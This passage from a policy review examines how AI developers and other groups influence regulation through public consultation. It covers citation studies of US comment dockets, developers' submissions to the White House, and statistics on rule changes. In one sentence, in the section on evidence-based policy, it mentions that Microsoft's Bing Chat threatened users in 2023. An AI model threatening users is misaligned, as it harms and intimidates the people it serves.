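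In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Those who chose an institution tended to prefer partnerships, either among several countries or between government and business, to a government or company acting alone.

Running an AI system or writing the rules for it is different from advising a regulator, so none of these surveys shows how people would react to developers as advisers. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same frontier AI rule to every respondent and randomly varying whether they say developers, independent researchers or both advised on it.

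The answer may also depend on the type of law. California's SB 53 sets goals and lets developers write their own safety frameworks. In *A Double-Edged Sword*, van Heerebeek and Bursens expect such laws to need closer cooperation between officials and companies. They predict that groups representing the regulated companies will find the cooperation legitimate, while groups representing the wider public will suspect capture. They are testing these predictions with survey data from Belgium.

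### From a short text to a real rule

In the experiments, people judged a consultation immediately after learning who took part. Most people affected by a real AI rule will never learn who attended the workshops, so the mix of participants may matter less to them. It could matter more if a newspaper or campaign group attacks the process for months. Experiments in which people read about a consultation only once cannot show which effect is stronger.

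Another problem with the comparison is that, in the Belgian study, the article for the no-consultation condition stated that neither business nor consumer groups had taken part, which agencies rarely announce. Beyers and Arras added this statement after a pilot in which the article did not mention consultation and many readers complained that they could not judge the procedure. The results therefore show how people react to open exclusion, and their reaction is probably worse than if they had heard nothing about the process.

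High acceptance also does not make a rule good. A mixed committee might agree on a safety test that misses the most dangerous models, while a private workshop of developers might find and fix the flaw. Going by the Belgian ratings, the public would probably still prefer the committee's procedure. To find out which rule was better, someone would have to run both tests on the same models.

### Consultation as mere approval

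Critics of consultation argue that officials can use it to win approval for a rule they have already chosen, by inviting comments, changing little and then citing the number of responses as proof of support. Groups that opposed the rule may also find it harder to attack once they have taken part in making it. Civil society groups have made similar complaints about the EU's Code of Practice. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares formal AI consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, concludes in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns.

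Beyers and Arras describe a related idea, co-optation, which they trace to the sociologist Philip Selznick. It holds that people closely involved in making a decision are less likely to oppose it later. Their results give it little support, since company leaders were no more willing to accept the packaging rule when business groups had sat on the committee. But those leaders had only read about a consultation, and an organisation that has spent months in working groups has more reason to defend the result.

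The evidence is mixed on the usual reply that excluding all groups is worse. Rasmussen and Reher's results seem to support it, because inviting neither type of group reduced perceived legitimacy about twice as much as inviting more business groups did. The Belgian results seem to contradict it, because citizens rated a business-only committee no higher than no consultation. Rasmussen and Reher also cite an earlier experiment on climate negotiations, by Bernauer and Gampfer, in which including only business groups was worse than including no groups.

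The results probably differ because cause groups still attended the business-heavy hearings, though in smaller numbers, but were excluded from the business-only committees. If so, hearing a few critics alongside many developers is much better for acceptance than hearing nobody, but hearing only developers may be no better.

This only partly answers the critics, who fear that people will accept sham consultations. Neither main experiment varied whether the consultation had changed the decision, so people might have given a sham the same ratings as a real consultation.

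A better defence of taking part is that outsiders can learn what an agency is planning and warn legislators or the press, which political scientists call fire-alarm oversight. If critics stay away, a developer's account may be the only detailed one that officials read. Warnings work best when officials publish the submissions and successive drafts, so that a group can show which of its objections they ignored. It also helps if officials must explain their decisions, as US agencies generally must for binding rules but not after a request for information. If officials neither publish these documents nor have to explain their decisions, a group has a stronger case for refusing to take part and saying why in public.

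## What developers and others put in written comments

When officials publish the submissions they receive, researchers can check what developers and their critics wrote. Tran and colleagues did this for AI policy in the United States, comparing how much evidence companies and other groups give regulators. They found that companies cite less than other groups do, whereas one might expect them to cite more if they were using information to capture AI policy.

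### Counting the evidence

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, where US agencies announce proposed rules and calls for comment, using terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". From 208 results they kept 40 dockets (files on individual proceedings) at 10 agencies. Each docket had to be closely about AI and have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, then removed duplicate letters from mass campaigns, unreadable files and extra attachments, leaving 2,664 comments.

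Tran and colleagues had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, copy out every citation and the sentence it supported. Because people cite sources in different ways, they wrote separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. To check the model, they marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of the items they had marked, depending on the type of item, and 80% to 82% of what it returned was correct. Such errors would distort a comparison between groups only if the model missed more citations from one group than from another.

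The final count was 26,540 citations. Websites accounted for 54%, research articles for 20%, government documents for 19% and legal sources for 6%.

Longer comments contain more citations, some organisations comment again and again, and some agencies ask for more evidence than others. Tran and colleagues used a regression that held length constant and allowed each organisation and each docket its own usual rate of citation. The last column below applies their ratios to their estimate of about four citations for a business comment of typical length:

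| Type of commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The differences among the four highest groups were not statistically significant. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade groups cited about three times as many legal sources and twice as many government documents as businesses did, but not significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, the figures for businesses alone understate the evidence industry supplies.

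Preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 41.9% of all research citations in comments to agencies. No type of commenter differed significantly from business on this measure. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, and the top 5% (38 organisations) made 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade groups, so heavy self-citation is not limited to industry.

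Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 48.6% for civil society organisations and 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, 75 of them to preprints, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study. Self-citations were 15.6% of the research that businesses cited and 40.3% of the research that universities cited, contrary to Tran and colleagues' statement that businesses refer to their own research most often.

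### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tran and colleagues interpret these differences with a typology from the political scientist Roger Pielke, in which an issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice towards one policy, while an honest broker widens the choice by presenting evidence for a range of options. They class civil society organisations as honest brokers because these groups cite every kind of source heavily, and businesses as issue advocates because businesses cite less and rely more on their own standing and experience.

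The number of citations in a comment is a poor guide to how many options it presents. A campaign group might cite forty papers that all support one licensing scheme, while a company cites three papers on three different schemes. Judged by citation counts, the group would look like the honest broker, even though the company gave the agency more options. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses or how it uses a source. Heavy citation can also be selective. Furnas and colleagues, whom they cite, found that congressional committees and think tanks on the two sides of US politics cited largely different science, and only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides.

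Citation counts also leave out much of the information that makes developers useful to a regulator. A developer may know how often a safety test raises a false alarm, or how many hours its engineers would need to complete a report, and can state that number without citing anything. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Tran and colleagues summarise, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A citation count therefore cannot show whether a comment without citations is the most useful one in the docket or bare assertion.

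Self-citation is hard to judge for the same reason. Anthropic sent written answers after a House committee hearing in June 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The answers linked to several of the company's own documents, including its usage policy, an announcement of models for national security customers, a post on transparency, and the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The product announcement is closer to advertising than the system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model, which nobody outside the company could have written from the same internal tests.

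The study also provides little evidence about frontier developers in particular. Its business group includes every kind of company that commented on AI, and very few companies train frontier models. The dockets cover AI in general, and because the study only includes those with a government response, it omits proposals that an agency dropped without responding. The number of dockets the results cover is also somewhat uncertain, because the table for one regression lists all 2,664 comments but only 26 dockets.

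The results also don't settle whether companies overwhelm officials with information, as Wagner feared, because Tran and colleagues held length constant. They found that a page from a business contains fewer citations than a page from a university, but a company could still send many more pages.

### What the public wrote about

Tran and colleagues dropped short comments, which removed about three-quarters of the original collection. Individuals wrote four-fifths of the dropped comments. Excluding short comments makes sense in a study of citations, but members of the public also tend to write about different subjects, which the remaining comments may underrepresent.

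*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the topics that different groups raised in submissions on the White House's AI Action Plan. Individuals wrote mainly about how AI affects people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing the technology. The finished plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

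Developers were a tiny minority of respondents. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to classify all the published responses. They discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else, including individuals, universities, campaign groups and companies outside the technology sector. In 463 responses from this last group, the writers offered no detailed policy but strongly opposed how companies are developing AI. Many described training on copyrighted works as theft.

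One of the discarded comments called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future. Excluding such comments makes sense for a researcher who wants usable proposals, but it makes the public look less hostile to AI than it was.

The match between the plan's topics and those in private-sector comments is weak evidence that the comments influenced the plan. According to NITRD, the White House requested comments on how to enhance American "AI dominance" and avoid unnecessarily burdensome requirements on companies. It had chosen much of the subject matter before anyone replied, and companies were the most likely to answer in those terms. Two submissions on the same topic may also take opposite positions. For example, a developer might write about security to oppose a testing rule that a safety group demands in its own submission.

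Researchers can get round this second problem by recording positions as well as topics. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith did so in a 2024 study of what companies and other non-state groups wanted from AI regulation in the EU. Tran and colleagues cite that study as an example of coding preferences. Other work on EU consultations has grouped responses automatically. Di Porto and colleagues, for example, sorted 830 responses on the AI Act and two other digital laws into clusters by topic. The clusters show roughly what a response is about, but not which passage put it in that cluster.

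*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that links counts of the topics raised in consultation responses to the text of those responses. The researchers tried it on 4,322 responses about the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law. The tool converts each submission to text, splits long documents into paragraphs and sends the usable ones to a language model. The model names the topics in each paragraph and copies out the exact words that support each one. A user can start from a table showing, for instance, how many business associations raised manipulative design, and then open the sentences in which they raised it.

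Bertaglia and colleagues compared the tool's 20,951 quotations with the original text and found that 99.1% matched. The model may have invented some of the roughly 190 that did not. A match proves only that the words are in the submission. The model may still have given them the wrong topic or overlooked a more important passage, and the researchers have not yet evaluated the topics systematically.

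The instructions list seven expected topics but let the model add others, and 11.4% of its findings fell outside the list, including some on age verification and the ownership of digital goods. In an AI consultation, the same feature could pick up public concerns that the government had not asked about. However, the tool handles tables and itemised policy recommendations poorly, which would matter because submissions on AI rules often contain such lists.

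### Three developers on frontier rules

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered the White House's request for comments in March 2025. The table below draws on quotations in Carvão and colleagues and on summaries in Lima-Strong's *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (2025) and Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*.

| Developer | Main claims | Support offered | Requests on frontier models |
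|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A patchwork of state laws slows innovation and weakens US leadership | Competition from China and the risks of Chinese models such as DeepSeek | Federal law that overrides state rules on frontier model security; a voluntary partnership with government |
| Google | Fragmented rules slow development; risk depends on how people use a model | A comparison between autocorrect and AI in an emergency room | Federal law that overrides state rules; no forced disclosure of trade secrets; no responsibility for customers' misuse |
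| Anthropic | Adversaries could misuse or steal powerful models | The effect that one stolen model could have on export controls; a forecast of the electricity that training will need | Government capacity to test models; stronger security at AI laboratories; tighter export controls |

Tech Brew (2025) reported that all three companies framed their requests in terms of national security. It counted 22 uses of "freedom" in OpenAI's 15 pages. The framing matched the administration's existing priority of American leadership in AI.

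In the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote, OpenAI and Google do not estimate how much a state law would cost them or how long it would delay a model, though they are better placed than anyone to know. Officials who wanted to weigh the burden of state laws would have had to ask both companies for figures. OpenAI gave California's SB 1047 as an example of the laws it wanted the federal government to override, but the governor had already vetoed that bill.

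*Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a reader's summary, reports that Anthropic forecast that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. The company asked the government to help build 50 gigawatts for the industry, about 4% of the capacity of the US grid. A forecast like this is more useful than a general warning because officials can ask for the assumptions behind it and later compare it with what happened. In March 2025, however, they could not check it directly, and Anthropic stood to gain from a larger electricity supply.

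The three also differed on how much government should require of developers. Google was willing to publish model cards, short documents describing a model's uses and limits. But in a passage about foreign rules, it wrote that governments should generally avoid "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models (quoted in IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*). Anthropic wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems for these risks".

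Anthropic's sentence is a weak statement against interest. The duty would begin only once there was evidence of serious risk, and Anthropic already tested its models, so the rule might have required little more of it.

The developers disagreed about chip exports, so officials could compare their arguments. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. Google objected that the existing controls were too burdensome, and OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the group facing the fewest restrictions. But OpenAI and Google wanted the same thing on state laws.

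Commenters made narrower requests when a binding rule was at stake. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) put forward a duty for companies to report to the Commerce Department on advanced models and large computing clusters. The proposal called for quarterly reports, and much of the argument was about how often companies should have to file them:

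- The business federation U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the government had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones.
- In CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), the technology trade association asked for reports once or twice a year.
- Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute and asked for broader quarterly reporting, so that officials would get a truer picture of safety tests. He also wanted a confidential channel for the companies' workers.
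- The think tank IAPS, in IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, also asked for a voluntary channel for staff and third parties.

The confidential channel matters because it would have given officials evidence beyond what the company chose to share. Requests this specific are also easy to compare with the final rule, since a researcher need only check how often companies must report and whether workers got a channel. But President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

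### The dispute over evidence before regulation

The Chamber's demand for justification raises the question of how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks it addresses should "meet a high evidentiary standard". A larger group, including many of the same researchers, published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* in *Science* in 2025.

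There is a good case for a high standard, because a ban on releasing a model could keep a useful product from millions of people, with no benefit to them if the feared harm is not real. Lawmakers may also find a mistaken rule hard to repeal. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. They also propose a blueprint that matches policies to possible future conditions. Lawmakers could then agree in advance on how to respond to a particular danger, which might help them act faster if it appeared.

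Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. They give several reasons why existing evidence may understate AI's risks. Developers choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no record of an unprecedented accident before it happens. Companies also pay for or carry out much of the research.

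Casper and colleagues add that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation before, including in disputes over tobacco, acid rain and climate change. They present a 1965 statement to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three use similar language, but that does not show that the 2024 letter was insincere or wrong, because someone who honestly doubts a risk would also ask for evidence.

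Casper and colleagues' strongest argument rests on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with an AI system, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, and its equivalent for food is a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. They list 15 aims for process rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

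They also explain why a government cannot rely on developers to volunteer the information. An opponent may later use an engineer's email about a danger against the company in court, so a company with no duty to document risks has a reason not to write them down, or even not to look for them.

Bommasani and colleagues are closer to this position than the dispute suggests. Casper and colleagues note in passing that the 2024 article also called for a registry, evaluations, incident reports and monitoring. They object that it gave regulators no particular role in these and that its milestones were too vague to show when researchers had met them. Both groups want more evidence, and they differ mainly on whether governments should compel developers to produce it.

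Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 authors had industry positions that the article did not disclose, including one as a vice president at Meta. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The objection is fair, since readers need to know who might gain from a delay, but it does not rebut the article's argument. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) later proposed giving a leading role to a large AI research conference, which industry ties would also complicate. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, so developers' research would feed into any consensus formed there.

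Casper and colleagues' case is weakest on cost. They call the cost of wrongly including some companies in a registration scheme "practically negligible" but give no estimate. The Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports were a process rule, but the Chamber and CCIA still objected to their frequency. A duty to hire outside assessors would cost much more than registration. A regulator could settle part of this disagreement by asking companies how many staff hours a report takes and checking the answers after the first year.

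Some lawmakers have since adopted process rules without waiting for proof of catastrophic harm. Casper and colleagues surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found no US rules in force on incident reporting or whistleblowers at AI companies. California's SB 53 now covers both, and New York's RAISE Act will also require incident reports. These reports should give officials in both states some evidence that does not depend on what developers choose to put in their comments.

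## Whether comments change final rules: statistics from federal rulemaking

Nobody can yet calculate how often developers' comments change federal rules on frontier AI, because US agencies have issued so few binding ones. Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments influenced rules in the AI dockets they studied, because many of the proposals and requests for information had not led to a regulation. The best statistics come from fields with a longer record, such as air pollution, transport and finance.

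Some of this evidence should apply to AI rules, because an agency writing a binding one would normally use the same notice-and-comment procedure and would also depend on companies for technical facts. Yackee's (2019) research review, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, describes two patterns that matter for AI. Pagliari and Young found that the more technically complex a financial rule was, the fewer types of participants took part. In one of Yackee's own studies, agencies with clear authority from Congress responded less to interest groups. Developers might therefore have more influence than the average commenter if an agency regulated frontier AI under an old or vague statute.

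The exact percentages apply less well to frontier AI rules. An air pollution rule may cover hundreds of factories, but there are so few frontier developers that an agency could find out what each one wants in a few phone calls.

### Whether business gets its way

In *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), Marissa Golden examined the comments on 11 rules at three agencies and the changes the agencies then made. Interest groups dominated the comments, but the agencies made few major changes, and Golden found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. However, eleven rules are too few to detect a moderate advantage. A company that likes the proposed rule may also want no major changes.

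Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied a larger sample of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), and concluded that business comments influenced the final rules and other comments did not. Susan Yackee used similar coding in a related study of 40 rules from four agencies and almost 1,500 comments. People read each comment and the proposed and final versions of the rule, then recorded which direction the comments favoured, which way the rule moved, and whether the agency adopted the main changes each commenter requested. Rules tended to move in the direction the comments favoured, and agencies adopted many specific recommendations.

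Coding a whole rule as either stricter or looser is a coarse measure. If an agency halves the fine for a late report but doubles the number of reports required, a coder must still pick one, and companies of different sizes might disagree about which is right.

According to Yackee, businesses seem to have more influence when other types of commenter do not oppose them, and they often bring more specialised knowledge. An agency that follows the only detailed comment it receives may simply be learning from it, and Yackee does not treat her results as proof of capture. In her later study of 36 Department of Transportation rules, businesses commented often and appeared to influence some rules, but they did not dominate. She suggests that comments from state and local officials may have helped prevent this by giving the department other information.

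### Coalitions and mass campaigns

Commenters often work together, which a comparison of individual comments can miss. *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (Nelson and Yackee, 2012) studies this coordination. Yackee's review lists it among several papers on those transport rules and a sample of almost 500 comments. The department had asked for comments on each rule before it wrote a proposal, so researchers could compare early requests with the proposal that followed. Early commenters appeared to shape the proposals and to stop some rules they did not want. Tran and colleagues cite the 2012 paper among studies showing that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content.

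These results may overstate the influence of early commenters on a typical rule, because an agency that asks for advice before drafting is probably still undecided. The effect of coalition size is also hard to isolate, because groups have more reason to join a coalition that looks likely to win.

The mix of organisations in a coalition also seems to matter. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015, and found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Dwidar gave the example of Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union. Agencies showed no such preference for coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business.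 They may favour the mixed coalitions because a company and a civil liberties group can agree only on modest requests, which an agency would find easier to accept from anyone.

Mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets its members and supporters to send identical or nearly identical comments, achieve much less. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,049 such campaigns in 22 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The researchers coded the campaigns' requests, other comments, the proposed and final rules, and the agency's replies. An earlier version of the paper reported that the EPA answered the vast majority of campaigns, but that the final rules bore little relation to what the campaigns requested.

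The conference version of *Lost in the Flood?* cautions that the data cannot definitively show direct influence. Campaigns tend to form around the most contested rules, where they also face powerful opponents, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the letters had no effect. Campaigns may also work indirectly. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord hand-coded whether each lobbying coalition got what it wanted in a random sample of rules. The *Conclusion* to the same work reports that campaigns are most likely to influence agencies by attracting the attention of members of Congress, and that coalitions with more members on their side win more often. But a prominent issue may attract both campaigners and politicians on its own.

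AI dockets also contain mass comment campaigns. Tran and colleagues reproduce two almost identical letters about AI and copyright, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business that serves entertainment companies.

### Why agencies cite comments they reject

In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory, 2026), Alexander Love tested whether agencies' replies to comments are evidence of influence, using 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies discuss comments in a final rule's explanatory preamble, so Love used text analysis to track changes in the binding provisions alone. Roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change in those provisions. Agencies systematically cited comments that they ultimately rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

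Love argues that agencies do this to protect their rules in court. Suppose a developer comments that a proposed safety test would cost $5 million per model. If the agency keeps the test and ignores the comment, the developer has a reason to sue. If the agency cites the comment and explains why it expects the cost to be nearer $1 million, the developer has a weaker case, even though the test hasn't changed. On this theory, rich companies get more citations partly because they can afford lawyers.

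Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, fits this account. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests for a different policy did so significantly less often. Agencies replied in much more detail to comments on a rule's legal foundation than to other comments, but rarely changed the policy in response to them.

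Companies may be preparing for court as well. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests submitted enormous comments, apparently to fill the record with material for a later lawsuit. However, when Libgober and Rashin coded 300 comments on 30 rules from six financial regulators for *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (2023), they found that most were purely informational and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. That is compatible with Love's theory, because an agency knows that a large bank can sue even if the bank doesn't mention it.

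An agency cannot satisfy two commenters who ask for opposite changes, and some comments are wrong, so Love's two-thirds figure does not measure how often agencies fail to listen. The procedure is partly meant to have agencies explain why they reject comments. An agency that simply felt obliged to explain itself would also cite comments it rejected, so Love's evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence that citation differs from influence.

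### Following one requirement at a time

A rule may contain hundreds of separate requirements, and an agency can tighten one while dropping another. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, therefore tracked individual obligations, such as a deadline, an emission limit or a duty to report. They chose 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, with 70,075 usable comments. A language model, GPT-5, helped identify the obligations and decide which comments addressed each one. Other software measured how closely the proposed and final wording matched. The 29 rulemakings with usable obligations produced 12,730 of them:

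| What happened to the obligation | Share |
|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 46.4% |
| Changed slightly in wording | 20.7% |
| Changed in substance | 27.4% |
| Disappeared | 1.6% |
| Appeared only in the final rule | 3.8% |

Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations in the proposed rules, while the EPA revised or dropped more than half of all the obligations. Even if it changed all 684, about nine-tenths of the obligations it changed had no matched comment. Fan and Yao suggest that most changes came from other forces, such as White House review, technical reconsideration within the agency, statutory deadlines and the threat of lawsuits.

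Of the 168 obligations that five or more commenters addressed, 69.0% changed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But part of this gap may come from differences between rulemakings. For example, a controversial rule might attract thousands of comments and change throughout, while an obscure rule attracts few and hardly changes. Pooling the two would make obligations with many comments appear more likely to change, even if comments made no difference within either rule. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of change were 1.54 times as high for those with many comments. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the true effect could be large or nonexistent.

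The EPA was no more likely to change obligations that commenters opposed than those they supported. It changed 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fan and Yao take this as evidence that the agency did not simply add up preferences. The comparison can't show whether commenters got what they wanted, because it counts a change in any direction. If a company asks the EPA to loosen an emission limit and the EPA tightens it, the obligation still counts as changed. Some obligations had both supporters and opponents, so they appear in both groups.

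Fan and Yao's most surprising finding is that, among heavily discussed obligations, organisations were the majority of commenters on 87% of those the EPA merely edited, compared with 57% of those it changed in substance. This gap deserves little weight, because the first figure rests on only 15 obligations. The software had labelled 58 as merely edited, but Fan and Yao checked by hand and found that it had often mislabelled real changes in people's duties as small edits. The gap remained after this correction, but the estimate was less precise, and it also depends on knowing which commenters were organisations.

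The public data omit organisations' names, so Fan and Yao guessed from each comment's title whether it came from an individual or an organisation. They attributed comments with "submitted by", "on behalf of" or "written by" in the title to individuals and all others to organisations. A comment submitted by a lawyer on behalf of a chemical company would therefore count as an individual's. Under a stricter method, only 4 of 111 heavily discussed obligations had mostly organisational commenters, which is too few to test the claim.

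The study probably misses many detailed industry comments. Across the EPA's dockets, 56.8% of comments consisted only of an attachment, a format many organisations use. Fan and Yao recovered the text of 1,634 attachments from a sample. The influence of comments may also vary with the administration. The link between comments and revision was strongest in rulemakings that the EPA proposed between 2010 and 2015, and weakest in rules it completed under President Trump.

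The measured rate of change depends on how researchers match proposed text to final text. Andrew Leahey, in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment*, reported that only one-third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule. In Fan and Yao's sample, about two-thirds survived, including those with slight edits. The two samples differ, but Fan and Yao found that the matching method alone can make a large difference. When they required a surviving obligation to keep its section number, the share counted as changed in substance rose from 27.4% to 61.8%, mostly because the EPA often renumbers provisions. Anyone using software to compare drafts of an AI rule would need to check that it doesn't count renumbered provisions as substantive changes.

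### What officials say they value

Statistics on outcomes do not show why an agency accepts one comment and rejects another. *Understanding the Factors That Impact Federal Rulemaking* (Topazian et al., 2024) surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who valued data and technical recommendations, according to Tran and colleagues. Yackee's review describes a similar pattern in Jewell and Bero's study of a California workplace ergonomics rule, which found that officials paid more attention to abstract and technical arguments than to moral and personal ones.

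This could explain the business advantage without assuming that officials favour business. An official who gives weight to good data, whoever supplies it, will often give more weight to the companies that have the data, which for frontier AI are mainly the developers. Still, former officials may remember themselves as more responsive to evidence than they were, and a comment can be useful to an agency without changing the rule.

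### Influence before and after the comment period

Most of these studies measure change from the proposed rule to the final one, so they can miss a company's success in getting what it wants into the proposal. Suppose an agency plans to make developers report their safety tests every month, but a developer persuades officials in a private meeting to propose quarterly reports instead. When the comment period opens, the developer supports the proposal and a safety group asks for monthly reports. The final rule requires quarterly reports. A statistical study would record no change and a failed request from the safety group, but it would not detect the developer's influence.

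The opposite error is also possible. An agency that wants quarterly reports might propose monthly ones to leave room for a concession. If developers complain and the final rule requires quarterly reports, the study would count the change as a win for developers, even though the agency had planned it.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined the EPA's rules on toxic air emissions. Before each proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal communications with the agency, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. Industry then submitted about 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%. Changes after the comment period favoured industry over the public interest by four to one. A study of only those changes would have found an industry advantage but missed a much larger imbalance in early access.

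The 84 contacts do not prove influence, because the EPA may have needed most of them to collect facts about factories. But Yackee concluded from surveys of early participants that private conversations seem to shape proposals and keep unwanted ones from being issued. In her study of one American state, the most successful groups were those with the resources to lobby in several ways, such as sending formal comments and also talking to officials privately. A study of comments alone could wrongly attribute those groups' success to their comments.

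The White House can also change rules after the comment period closes. Its Office of Management and Budget reviews significant rules from most agencies shortly before publication, and interest groups can lobby there too. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) analysed more than 1,500 regulations and found that lobbying was associated with change during this review. According to Yackee's review, rules that attracted such lobbying changed by an average of 18% at the final review between 2005 and 2011. Comparing proposed and final text would mix these changes with any that resulted from public comments.

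### Rules that never appear

Studies of final rules also leave out rules that an agency abandoned or never proposed. For example, the executive order behind the Commerce Department's 2024 plan to require reports on advanced AI models was revoked before the department issued a final rule. A sample of completed rules would therefore miss any influence companies had on the plan's outcome.

Agencies can often choose whether to start a rulemaking. West and Raso, whose work Yackee reviews, found that statutes specifically required fewer than half of the rules they studied. Researchers can find some of the rulemakings that never started by studying petitions, in which outsiders formally ask an agency to make a rule. Walters (2019) found that petitions rarely transform environmental regulation. But because petitions record only written requests, they don't show which rules officials decided not to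 attempt because they expected an industry to fight them.

Larger samples cannot solve these problems unless researchers also know what an agency intended before it heard from anyone. If an agency already planned to exempt small AI models and a developer asked for that exemption, most statistical methods would count the request as successful even though it changed nothing.

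## How the EU's Code of Practice changed from draft to draft

The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice published three drafts before the final version and explained many of their changes in the second draft. Readers can therefore follow a provision from one version to the next and compare it with what developers were asking for at the time. However, the first draft may already reflect outside comments, because the drafters had read submissions from an opening consultation (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024)).

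### Why companies cared about a voluntary code

The AI Act describes providers' duties only in broad terms. For example, a provider of a model with systemic risk must "assess and mitigate" that risk, but the Act doesn't list the dangers to test for. Lacourt (2024) explains in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage codes of practice that fill in such details. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* therefore described the drafting of the code as the real fight over these rules.

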